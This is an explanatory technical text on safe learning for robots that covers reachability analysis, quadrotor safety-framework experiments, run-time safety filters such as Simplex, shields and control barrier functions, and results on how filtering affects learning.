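At a distance of 1 metre, the robot can safely travel at up to 2 m/s. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the robot first covers another 0.1v metres, so the condition becomes 0.1v + v²/4 ≤ d and the highest safe speed at 1 metre drops to about 1.8 m/s.

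When the robot is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, it needs 2.25 metres to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the wall 0.38 seconds later at about 2.2 m/s. Until then, it is still in the constraint set and a monitor that checks only for contact reports no problem, but no action can prevent the collision.

The quantity d − v²/4 is the robot's margin. Under full braking, d and v²/4 fall at the same rate, so the margin stays constant until the robot stops. A robot with zero margin can therefore still stop just short of the wall. As long as the margin is positive, the robot can accelerate, swerve or try something new. The formula does not depend on the learned policy, so the same limit applies before and after every update, provided that something reliably applies the brakes when the margin reaches zero.

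### A game against the worst disturbance

A drone in gusty wind has no safety formula as simple as the one for braking. The general method for calculating safe sets is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, 2017) explain as a game between two players. One player controls the robot and tries to keep it out of the failure states. The other chooses the disturbance, within an assumed range, and tries to force the robot into them. The disturbance can represent wind, errors in the dynamics model or the movements of another vehicle.

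The rules favour the second player, who at each instant sees the first player's action before responding, but cannot see its future actions. Real wind does not react to a pilot like this. Bansal and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for whatever the controller does.

"Does the robot ever fail?" is a yes-or-no question, which is awkward to calculate with. The method replaces it with a number in three steps:

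1. Define a margin l(x) for each state x that is negative in the failure states and positive outside them. For the robot and the wall, l is simply the distance d.
2. Score each run by the smallest margin that occurs at any time. A near miss followed by a long retreat gets the score of the near miss.
3. Let the value W(x) be the score of a run that starts in x when both players play as well as possible.

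The safe set consists of the states where W(x) is at least zero. In the braking example without delay or disturbance, W is d − v²/4, the distance left when the robot has stopped. At 1 metre and 1 m/s, W is 0.75 metres. At 1 metre and 3 m/s, W is −1.25 metres, so the robot would need 1.25 metres more to stop safely.

To find W for a more complicated robot, a program works backwards in time. With no time left to play, W equals l. For a moment slightly earlier, the program finds the command that does most for W at each state, assuming the worst disturbance for that command. It then keeps either the resulting value or l(x), whichever is lower, and steps back again. As the steps become very short, this procedure turns into the equation

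min{ l(x) − W(x,t), ∂W/∂t + max_u min_d ∂W/∂x · f(x,u,d) } = 0

Here f is the dynamics model, u is the command and d now stands for the disturbance. The slope ∂W/∂x gives the direction in which the robot's state becomes safer. Once further steps no longer change W inside the safe set, the result holds for all later time.

The calculation also produces a simple *fallback controller*, which takes over when the learned policy's action is unacceptable. It always applies the command that achieves the maximum in the equation.

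Bansal and colleagues distinguish the actual unsafe set from the *effective* unsafe set, which also contains every state from which the disturbance can force a failure. In air traffic control, for example, two aircraft less than five miles apart are in the actual unsafe set, but if they are six miles apart and closing fast, they may already be in the effective unsafe set.

*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrects the theorem that connects W to the safe set. The standard version omits the condition that if the disturbance can push the robot at two different velocities, it can also produce every velocity in between. In the paper's counterexample, the disturbance can push only fully left or fully right, and W is zero at some states from which the controller can dodge the obstacle. The error affects only states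 where W is exactly zero, so an engineer can avoid it by requiring a small positive margin. Hirsch and colleagues see no immediate concern for practitioners.

### Why grids run out of room

A computer usually solves the equation on a grid of evenly spaced values for each state variable and stores W at every grid point. The braking robot has two variables, distance and speed, so 51 values for each give 2,601 points. Each additional variable multiplies the number of points by 51.

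On a current workstation graphics processor, the program in Weekly and Bayen's *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) solved a pursuit problem with three variables at this resolution in 8.9 milliseconds, and one with four variables, or 6.8 million points, in 0.22 seconds. A full model of a drone has twelve variables, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change. It would need about 3 × 10²⁰ points and, at the same speed per point, would take more than 300,000 years to solve. Faster hardware does little to raise the practical limit of grid methods, which *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts at about five variables.

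Engineers can sometimes split a large model into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues describe the use of this approach to calculate safe sets for quadrotors (drones with four rotors) with six and ten state variables. The result is exact for some models, while for others the engineer must treat some variables as if an opponent controlled them, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller than necessary.

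Fast computation on small models is still valuable for a robot that keeps learning. Until recently, a typical calculation took minutes to hours, so engineers did it once before the mission and stored the answer. Weekly and Bayen argue that a stored set becomes outdated as soon as the dynamics or the disturbances change. Their program can recompute a coarse four-variable set 61 times a second, often enough to follow such changes. Their main application is a simulation of six drones that respond to wildfires, but they have not yet tested a continually recomputed set as a safeguard on a real robot.

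### Learned approximations

A neural network can estimate W without storing a value at every grid point. DeepReach, the best-known example of this approach, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. The network can then estimate W at any state, but the estimate can be wrong anywhere, including at states never sampled in training. If W is really −0.1 at some state and the network returns +0.1, the robot treats that state as safe even though it can no longer avoid harm from there.

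Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, reduce this risk with a statistical test. They simulate a learned policy from many randomly chosen states, and for each one they also simulate a slightly different starting state. They record how far the two paths drift apart and subtract an allowance for the drift from the margins before they accept a state as safe. To keep the rate of excessive drift below ε, with a chance of at most β that the test itself misleads them, they need

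N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

samples for each quantity they estimate. With ε at 1% and β at 0.1%, N is about 1,600, however many state variables the robot has. This explains why the method can handle a drone with twelve variables.

The test gives a weaker guarantee than a grid calculation because it only limits how often the method wrongly accepts states drawn at random from the chosen distribution. A flying drone does not visit states at random, and if its policy keeps returning to wrongly accepted states, their rarity in that distribution offers little protection. The guarantee also applies only to the policy used to simulate the paths, so updating that policy requires new samples.

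Because the allowance for drift excludes many safe states, Smith and colleagues try to recover some of them during the flight. Near the edge of the accepted region, the program simulates a batch of flights from a small ball of states and shrinks the ball until a batch contains no failures. If the drone is outside both the accepted region and the ball, a model-based controller steers it back towards one of them. Smith and colleagues tested this combination only in simulated drone races, where it overtook safely more often than other methods.

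*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee by bounding how far the network can depart from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at any state in the region of interest, sampled or not. It then uses this bound to derive two sets, one guaranteed to lie inside the true safe set and the other guaranteed to contain it. An engineer can use the inner set and treat the states between the two as unsafe.

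### Fisac's framework for safe learning

An engineer can calculate with a simple model instead of a complete one, and treat everything the simple model leaves out as a disturbance. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They wanted a safeguard that works with any learning algorithm and interferes only when necessary. Their problem is *safe exploration*, which means trying new behaviour while keeping to a safety bound during the trials.

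They tested the framework on quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target height in a laboratory. The model has only two state variables, the height and the vertical speed:

height' = speed

speed' = kᴛu + g + k₀ + d(x)

The thrust command u lies between 0 and 1, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, −9.8 m/s². Fisac and colleagues determined the constants kᴛ and k₀ by placing the quadrotor on a scale and measuring how much the reading fell as the thrust increased. The unknown function d(x) stands for everything else that affects the vertical motion. The failure states are those below the floor or above the ceiling at 2.8 metres.

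The first part of the framework estimates a range for d(x). The program subtracts the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration and fits a Gaussian process, the statistical model that Gahlawat and colleagues use for their tubes, to the differences. At each height and speed, the program takes the range that contains d(x) with 95% probability, which is the best estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, and uses it to calculate W.

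The second part is the override, which lets the learned policy control the quadrotor wherever W(x) is above zero and switches to the fallback controller everywhere else. Fisac and colleagues call this rule *least restrictive* because it doesn't restrict the learned policy until the quadrotor reaches the boundary of the safe set. Other override rules, including those based on barrier functions, begin to correct the policy earlier.

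The third part checks whether the range is still credible. A new calculation of the safe set takes seconds or minutes, and the quadrotor may meet conditions in the meantime that the old range does not cover. After each new measurement, the program therefore recalculates the probability that d(x) lies within the old range at the present state. This probability is 95% at first. If new measurements move the best estimate by one standard deviation, it falls to about 83%, and if they move it by two, to about 48%. Below a threshold that the engineer has chosen, the fallback controller takes over even if the quadrotor is well inside the safe set. The complete rule is

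use the learned policy if W(x) > 0 and the confidence is above the threshold; otherwise use the fallback controller

This check is local, covering only the quadrotor's current state. A range that is correct at one height may be wrong closer to the floor, where the quadrotor may need it next. Fisac and colleagues therefore also describe a global check, based on a theorem about the contours of W. Suppose W is 0.8 at the current state and the range is correct everywhere along the contour where W equals 0.3. The fallback controller can then keep the quadrotor within that contour forever, even if the range is wrong elsewhere. The global check requires calculating the probability that the range is correct along a whole contour at once, but existing numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time. The flight experiments used the local check.

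### Three flights

In the first experiment, a quadrotor started in mid-air with all its policy parameters set to zero, so the policy commanded no thrust and the quadrotor fell. When it reached the boundary of the safe set, the fallback controller applied full thrust and stopped it a short distance above the floor. The target height alternated between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres, so the task required flight close to the ground. The safe set was based on a fixed disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s², and neither the learned range nor the confidence check was active.

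For the next few seconds, control switched rapidly between the two controllers, because the learner had little success at first and the fallback controller kept intervening. This slowed the learning, since the learner could not observe the results of its own commands while the fallback controller was in charge. After about 40 seconds the policy could climb towards the target, and after 60 seconds it followed the target roughly, and the fallback controller overrode it only during steep descents. The quadrotor never crashed. Because the initial policy was about as bad as a flight controller can be, few experiments show so directly that a bound can hold whatever the policy does.

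The second experiment tested all the parts together. The quadrotor began with a hand-tuned policy and the same disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s², and after 10 seconds of flight the program estimated a new range from the data. The new safe set was much larger than the first. It was in fact too large, because the Gaussian process had too few measurements. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new range. The confidence check then activated the fallback controller several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor, even though the calculated safe set allowed it to go there. A third calculation, with 20 seconds of data, gave a set of intermediate size, and the overrides for low confidence stopped. By then the quadrotor had left the original cautious set, but it had always stayed inside the set that the calculations finally settled on.

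For the third experiment, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed range of ±2 m/s², which easily covered the model's errors in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards at the quadrotor. The quadrotor had to use some of its control authority to stay level, which disturbed its vertical motion, more strongly near the floor. Without the confidence check, it hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the program detected that the measurements no longer fitted the range, and the fallback controller kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

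The fan experiment is the most informative of the three because it violated the assumption behind the safe set. The check protected the quadrotor when the safe set alone did not. But the fan's disturbance was easy to detect because it grew gradually as the quadrotor descended. The program could measure a moderate disturbance before the quadrotor met a dangerous one. The program can respond to a disturbance only after measuring it, so it might respond too late to a sudden downdraught at the edge of a building.

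The experiments were also small. An on-board controller handled the sideways motion, so the learner controlled only the height. Cameras on the walls measured the quadrotor's position precisely, and the safe-set calculations ran on a laptop. The results show that the framework works on a real machine with two state variables, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work on a walking robot or an arm with seven joints.

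*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability and constraints that the design merely encourages. The constraint in the first quadrotor flight is of the first kind if the disturbance stayed within ±1.5 m/s². Once the program estimates the range from data, the guarantee can only be probabilistic. This guarantee is easy to misread because the 95% applies to each state separately. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the chance that the range was correct at all of them would be only 36%. Errors at neighbouring states tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but still below 95%.

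### The price of caution

A guarantee against the worst disturbance in a range restricts the robot more as the range grows. For example, a slope or a person leaning on the robot might push it towards the wall while it brakes. The push subtracts from the 2 m/s² of deceleration that the motors can provide, so the highest safe speed at 1 metre from the wall falls as the engineer allows for stronger pushes.

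| Strongest push allowed for | Highest safe speed at 1 m |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.7 m/s |
| 1.0 m/s² | 1.4 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.0 m/s |
| 2.0 m/s² | 0 |
| More than 2.0 m/s² | No safe state at any distance |

In the last row the safe set is empty, because the push could drive even a stationary robot into the wall. The engineer therefore can't rule out a crash, though one may not happen. The override also has no boundary to keep the robot within.

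Assuming too narrow a range of pushes has worse consequences than assuming too wide a range. If the real push never exceeds 0.3 m/s², the robot could safely travel at 1.84 m/s, so an engineer who allows for 1.0 m/s² gives up almost a quarter of its speed. If the engineer allows for only 0.3 m/s² and the push is really 1.0 m/s², a robot that starts braking at 1.84 m/s hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

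In conventional robust control, as Brunke and colleagues describe it, the engineer fixes the range of disturbances and the controller at the design stage. The robot then stays as cautious as its designers' initial ignorance required for its whole working life. If it can measure the disturbances it meets, the range can shrink and the safe set can grow. Fisac and colleagues conclude that "the relation between safety and learning is reciprocal" because safety allows the robot to keep learning, and what it learns about its own dynamics makes the safety calculation less cautious.

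The engineer has to choose two settings in this framework. The first is the probability with which the range must contain the disturbance. Raising it from 95% to 99.9% makes the range about two-thirds wider, and the safe set may become small or empty. A narrower range gives the learner more states to explore but makes the confidence check more likely to interrupt it. The second setting is the confidence threshold. A threshold just below 95% causes overrides after minor deviations, but a low one lets the robot continue for longer with a model that may be wrong.

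Data can also enlarge the safe set by mistake, as it did in the second flight after the first 10 seconds. The robot takes measurements where it has been, but the boundary of the safe set usually lies where it has seldom or never been. The Gaussian process has to extrapolate from the measurements to the boundary, and its uncertainty estimate is only as good as its assumptions about how smoothly the disturbance varies. If a robot has driven only on dry parts of a floor, it cannot tell from its measurements how far it would slide on a wet part.

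## Overriding the learned policy at run time

A safe set protects a robot only if something enforces it. In Fisac's quadrotor flights, a switch handed control to a fallback controller at the edge of the set. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*. It suits a policy that keeps changing, because the check depends on the robot's state and the proposed action, not on the policy's parameters. The four main designs differ in what engineers must supply beforehand and in how the robot responds to an unacceptable action.

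| Design | What the engineer must supply | What happens to an unacceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | A fallback controller, and the set of states from which it can recover | The fallback controller takes over |
| Shield | A model with a finite number of states, and the rules to obey | The shield blocks it or substitutes a permitted action |
| Control barrier function | A formula for the safety margin, and a dynamics model | The filter changes it as little as possible |
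| Predictive safety filter | A dynamics model, a way of finding backup plans, and a safe end state such as standstill | The robot follows its last safe plan |

### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified high-performance controller, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that selects which one drives the motors. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running. A learned policy can serve as the high-performance controller because the design does not depend on how that controller works.

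*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *recoverable* if the fallback controller, starting from that state, keeps the robot within the recoverable set, and so within its limits, from then on. The set therefore depends on the fallback controller. For example, if the braking robot's fallback controller used only half of the available deceleration, the highest recoverable speed at 1 metre from the wall would drop from 2 m/s to 1.4 m/s.

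The monitor must also switch early enough. A common technique is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest possible change before the next check. Suppose the monitor checks the braking robot ten times a second and the policy can accelerate the robot at up to 1 m/s². At 2 m/s, the margin d − v²/4 can fall by 0.31 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch while the margin is still at least that large.

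A fallback controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to a neural network that balanced a real pendulum. The pendulum swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm, and the controller has to keep it upright. The researchers described the recoverable states with a single number,

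xᵀPx < 1

where x contains the two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix P defines an ellipsoid around the upright position. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the number approached 1 and the fallback controller took over. The network regained control once the number had fallen below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth.

A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the state one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region between checks. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time. They argued that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and no failure occurred in their experiments. The choice is reasonable, but it means the safety claim rests partly on test results instead of proof.

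The system also protects the monitor from the learning software. The neural network runs under Linux in one isolated part of the computer, while the monitor, the fallback controller and the motor connections are in another. If the network crashes or responds too late, the monitor detects that no new command has arrived and switches to the fallback controller. Limits that a learning system cannot override require some separation of this kind. A monitor that runs as an ordinary program beside the learner could stop working if the learner fills the computer's memory.

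In the traditional design, the fallback controller stays in charge once it takes over, which is inconvenient for a robot that is supposed to keep learning. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for returning control to the neural network and retrained the network while the system ran, so that it would need fewer overrides. Their examples include a ground rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

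### Shields for discrete models

A *shield* protects a robot whose situation an engineer can describe with a finite number of states. The engineer lists the possible actions in each state and the states they can lead to, then writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. One rule might be that after an alarm the robot must not move until someone resets it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes using shields to enforce such rules on individual actions during reinforcement learning. As in the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, a program works backwards from the forbidden states, here to determine which actions still allow the robot to obey the rules later.

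Suppose a delivery robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and each time step uses one unit of charge whether or not the robot moves. The robot is safe as long as its remaining charge is at least the number of steps back to the charger. If it is six steps away with seven units left, it may move closer or wait. The shield blocks a move away from the charger, which would leave the robot seven steps away with six units.

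The result is exact for the model, but it applies to the real robot only if the robot behaves like the model. If crossing a carpet uses two units per step, more than the model assumes, the robot may stop in the corridor even though the shield worked as designed. An engineer can include both rates in the model, but only after anticipating the effect of carpets. Each added quantity also multiplies the number of states, so shields are better suited to decisions such as which room to enter than to controlling individual joints.

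### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor leaves the policy alone until the robot reaches a threshold and then takes control away completely. A *control barrier function* makes the intervention gradual. The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and requires every command to satisfy

h' ≥ −c·h

Here h' is the rate at which h changes, and c is a positive number. When the robot has plenty of margin, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−ct), which never becomes negative.

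For the braking robot, h is the margin d − v²/4. The distance d falls at the rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate a, the commanded acceleration. Therefore

h' = −v − v·a/2

At a distance of 2 metres and a speed of 2 m/s, h is 2 − 1 = 1 and h' is −2 − a. The condition becomes −2 − a ≥ −c, or

a ≤ c − 2

With c = 1, the acceleration must be at most −1 m/s². If the policy proposes +1, the filter changes the command to −1, the closest value that satisfies the condition. With c = 2, the limit is 0, so the robot may hold its speed but not increase it.

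| c | Acceleration limit at 2 m/s, 2 m from the wall | Acceleration limit at 2 m/s, 1.1 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 m/s² | −1.95 m/s² |
| 1 | −1 m/s² | −1.9 m/s² |
| 2 | 0 | −1.8 m/s² |
| 20 | +18 m/s², so no practical limit | 0 |

A small c makes the robot slow down early and gently, even when it could still safely accelerate. Increasing c leaves the policy unrestricted for longer, but the robot must then brake harder near the edge, where a delay or modelling error matters most.

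A large c can also break the guarantee on a digital controller, which holds each command until its next update. Suppose the robot is 1.1 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, so that h is 0.1, and the controller updates ten times a second. With c = 20, the filter lets the robot keep its speed. After a tenth of a second, the robot is 0.9 metres from the wall and needs 1 metre to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. With c = 1, the robot has to brake at 1.9 m/s² from the same state and has a margin of 0.09 metres at the next update.

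There is no general method for finding h. In every safe state, h must leave the robot at least one available command that satisfies the condition. For the braking robot, full braking always satisfies it because it makes h' zero. The distance d alone would not work as h. Its rate of change is −v, which no acceleration can alter instantly, so the filter might act too late to slow a robot that is going too fast. When engineers want to limit a position directly, they use a version of the condition that also includes the second derivative of h.

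### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action only if a safe backup plan still exists after it. The robot begins with such a plan, such as braking to a stop. When the policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the resulting state and searches for a plan from there. If it finds one, the robot takes the action and stores the new plan. Otherwise, the robot follows the plan it already has. Because the robot replaces its plan only after finding a new one, it always has a safe way to continue, provided that the predictions are accurate and the plan ends in a state where the robot can safely remain.

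Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate the braking robot at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, again starting 2 metres from the wall at 2 m/s. The robot would then be 1.80 metres from the wall, moving at 2.1 m/s, and could stop within 1.10 metres. The predictive filter therefore accepts this action, which the barrier function with c = 1 changed to braking. The predictive filter intervenes only when the next action would use up the remaining margin, so the policy has more freedom but the eventual intervention is more abrupt.

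*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. If the fallback controller suggests a bad plan, the system doesn't adopt it. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

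Prediction is especially useful for a robot that can't respond at once. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports tests on ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot that cannot change its horizontal velocity in mid-air. The safety filter treated ARCHER as a point whose velocity it could command, and a separate controller tried to follow those commands. An ordinary barrier filter can fail in this setup if it lets the robot approach an obstacle faster than the controller can correct its velocity. Two predictive filters that accounted for the full motion of a hop kept ARCHER safe throughout the hardware trial. One used a neural network to estimate the extra safety margin needed 100 times a second, so the margin could grow during flight and shrink after landing.

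### Filtering a humanoid's joint commands

A walking humanoid has far too many state variables for a grid calculation of its safe set. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) instead put barrier conditions on the position and velocity of each joint and the distances between parts of the body, which are easy to calculate, and added the motors' torque limits. Several hundred times a second, their filter solves for joint accelerations that satisfy all these conditions and stay as close as possible to the learned policy's command. One version measures closeness by the change in torque and the other by the change in acceleration.

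The filter was tested on a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, in runs of about a minute each. During training, the policy had already learned to respect position and torque limits. The table gives the number of violations per second on the real robot.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
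| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version reduced total violations by 92%, but almost all of the reduction was in torque-limit violations. A simple limiter that clips excessive torques could have removed most of those without a barrier function. The filter did little to reduce joint-velocity violations, and the acceleration version had more of them than the unfiltered policy. In simulation, both versions eliminated every violation.

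The difference between simulation and hardware is consistent with the theory. The manufacturer's model of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of the robot's weight, and the researchers could correct it only approximately. The filter estimates the remaining forces from the robot's motion, but the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. If the resulting error in a joint's acceleration is at most δ, a joint that starts within its velocity limit can exceed that limit by at most δ/λ, where λ plays the same role as c. For example, an error of 5 rad/s² with λ = 10 allows an excess of 0.5 rad/s. The guarantee therefore covers a slightly enlarged safe set, whose size depends on the model's error.

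On the Kinova Gen3, a seven-jointed arm, the filter eliminated all violations. When the researchers gave the learned policy the wrong reference position for its joints, the arm exceeded a joint limit and shut itself down without the filter, but stayed within the limit with it. In normal operation, the filter didn't measurably change the arm's path. This is good evidence that a filter can avoid interfering when the policy already behaves well and the model is accurate.

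The H1 filter does not prevent falls, and this gap is at least as important as what the filter covers. In 200 simulated trials at high walking speed, the unfiltered policy always ended in a joint-limit violation or a collision between parts of the body, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the humanoid violated no limits but fell after about 3 seconds in every trial. Muraccioli and colleagues describe this as converting unsafe violations into "physically admissible failures". The distinction makes sense for protecting the robot's joints, but a falling humanoid is still dangerous to a person standing beside it.

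The conditions can also conflict. On uneven simulated ground, the filter sometimes found no accelerations that satisfied all of them, with a failure rate of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. The robot then either damped its joints or returned temporarily to the learned policy with clipped torques. Neither fallback has the original guarantee. The braking robot avoids this problem because full braking is always acceptable, but a humanoid in mid-stride may have no equivalent command.

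### ATACOM: giving the learner only safe actions

A filter corrects actions after the policy has chosen them. ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", instead changes what the policy's commands mean, so that every command produces a safe movement. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state, and add a variable μ for the remaining margin:

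k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

The states that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold, and the learner's commands specify movements along it. Moving towards the limit reduces μ, but the method makes μ change more slowly as it shrinks, so μ doesn't reach zero in finite time. The effect resembles that of a barrier function. The engineer has to supply the limits and a dynamics model, but no fallback controller or initial safe policy.

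The argument holds for continuous motion, but a digital controller moves the robot in small straight steps. A person who walks around a circle with a radius of 1 metre by always stepping along the tangent drifts slightly further outside the circle with each step. After 1 metre, the person is 5 millimetres outside with steps of 1 centimetre, and half a millimetre outside with steps of 1 millimetre. ATACOM therefore includes a correction that steers the robot back to the surface, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes as necessary when the controller works in discrete time.

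*Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), a Robohub article by ATACOM's developers, says that discrete time prevents the violations from being exactly zero, although a higher control frequency can make them arbitrarily small. It says this isn't a major problem, since real robots have noisy sensors and imperfect motors anyway. This is reasonable if the engineer includes a buffer. If an arm must stay 20 millimetres from a table and the largest violation is 1 millimetre, setting the limit at 21 millimetres keeps the arm far enough away. But to choose the buffer, the engineer needs a number for the largest violation, which "arbitrarily small" doesn't provide.

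Their early experiments used simulated robots that learned air hockey. The 2024 work used a real arm, which had to hit a puck towards the opponent's goal while staying within its joint limits and the edges of the table. Liu and colleagues report that the arm safely continued to improve its policy on the real table, whereas earlier ATACOM work had run only finished policies on hardware. Learning on the real table is more relevant evidence for lifelong learning than a test of a fixed policy, though air hockey is one task in a carefully modelled setting. They also prove that bounded disturbances cause only bounded constraint violations. A later extension, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), used three simulated test tasks.

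ATACOM also checks only one step at a time. Its developers give the example of prey that avoids each predator at every moment but lets a group of predators surround it. A mobile robot among people could get trapped in the same way. A safe set that accounts for the other agents' future movements would exclude such traps, but it must be computed first.

### What filtering does to learning

Overrides can slow learning down, as they did in Fisac's first quadrotor flight. But Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter doesn't have to permanently limit how good the learned policy can become, as engineers have worried it does.

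Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter φ, which takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action that the robot carries out. A perfect filter always returns a safe action, meaning one that keeps the robot in the largest possible safe set, and leaves every safe action unchanged. The theorem treats the filter as part of the robot's environment, so for the learner, an unsafe action has the same effect as the safe action that replaces it.

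Let V(s) be the highest total reward that the robot can expect from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ, and let s' be the next state. For a robot that learns with the filter,

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ·E[V(s')] }

where r is the immediate reward and E stands for the average over possible next states. For an ideal robot that considers only safe actions,

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')] }

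As a ranges over all actions, φ(s,a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The two equations are therefore equivalent, and because γ is less than 1, they have the same unique solution. The best filtered policy thus achieves the same return as the best policy that never takes an unsafe action. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment can also find the best policy in the filtered one, provided it still explores enough.

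The theorem assumes that every run begins in the safe set, that the rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also assumes a perfect filter, which engineers can rarely build. If a filter forbids some safe actions, the same argument shows only that the robot can become as good as the remaining actions allow. The barrier filter with c = 1 would limit performance in this way, because it made the braking robot slow down when it could still safely accelerate.

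For a robot that learns throughout its working life, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that nothing changes, because a worn brake alters the dynamics and a new job alters the rewards. The theorem could apply again after each change, with a new filter if necessary, but it doesn't specify how long learning takes. If conditions change every month and learning takes two months, the robot never reaches the guaranteed performance.

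Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled car, which had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and drive quickly along a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a stop. With this filter, the car never hit a wall or pillar during training in five runs of each task. A quicker filter, based on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations but fewer than the unfiltered methods. The final policies performed at least as well as those trained without a filter. In the circle task, the simulation-based filter also made learning faster because the car wasted less time on crashes.

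These tests support the theorem's main claim, but they don't show that it will hold on hardware. Accurate prediction is much easier in a simulator than on a real robot. The tasks also stayed the same throughout, so the tests don't check the assumption that lifelong learning is most likely to violate.

### An enforced bound and a learned habit

The theorem guarantees the performance of the policy and filter together, but doesn't make the policy safe without the filter. If the braking robot's policy proposes +1 m/s² and the filter changes it to −1, the robot gets the same reward as if the policy had proposed −1, so the reward doesn't train the policy to prefer the safe proposal.

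*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) aims to train a policy that avoids unsafe actions by itself, so that the robot can work without a safety filter. During training in simulation, a barrier filter corrects the policy's unsafe actions, and the learner receives a penalty whenever the filter intervenes. Yang and colleagues point out that noisy sensors and a humanoid's limited computing time make a filter harder to run on the actual robot.

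They first trained policies to steer a simulated point robot around obstacles to a goal. The table gives the success rates in 1,000 randomly generated test environments.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

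In tests without a filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. The penalty made the largest difference to success in these tests. Adding the filter to the penalty during training improved the result by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The filter was more useful when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. The policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of the tests, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

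Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and tested it on hardware without a filter. The G1 walked around obstacles even when an operator's velocity commands would have taken it into them. It also climbed stairs 14 centimetres high indoors and similar ones outdoors. It succeeded on steps 30 centimetres high, whereas with a policy trained without the barrier method it caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues report no success rates for these demonstrations, so the results don't establish how often the G1 would fail.

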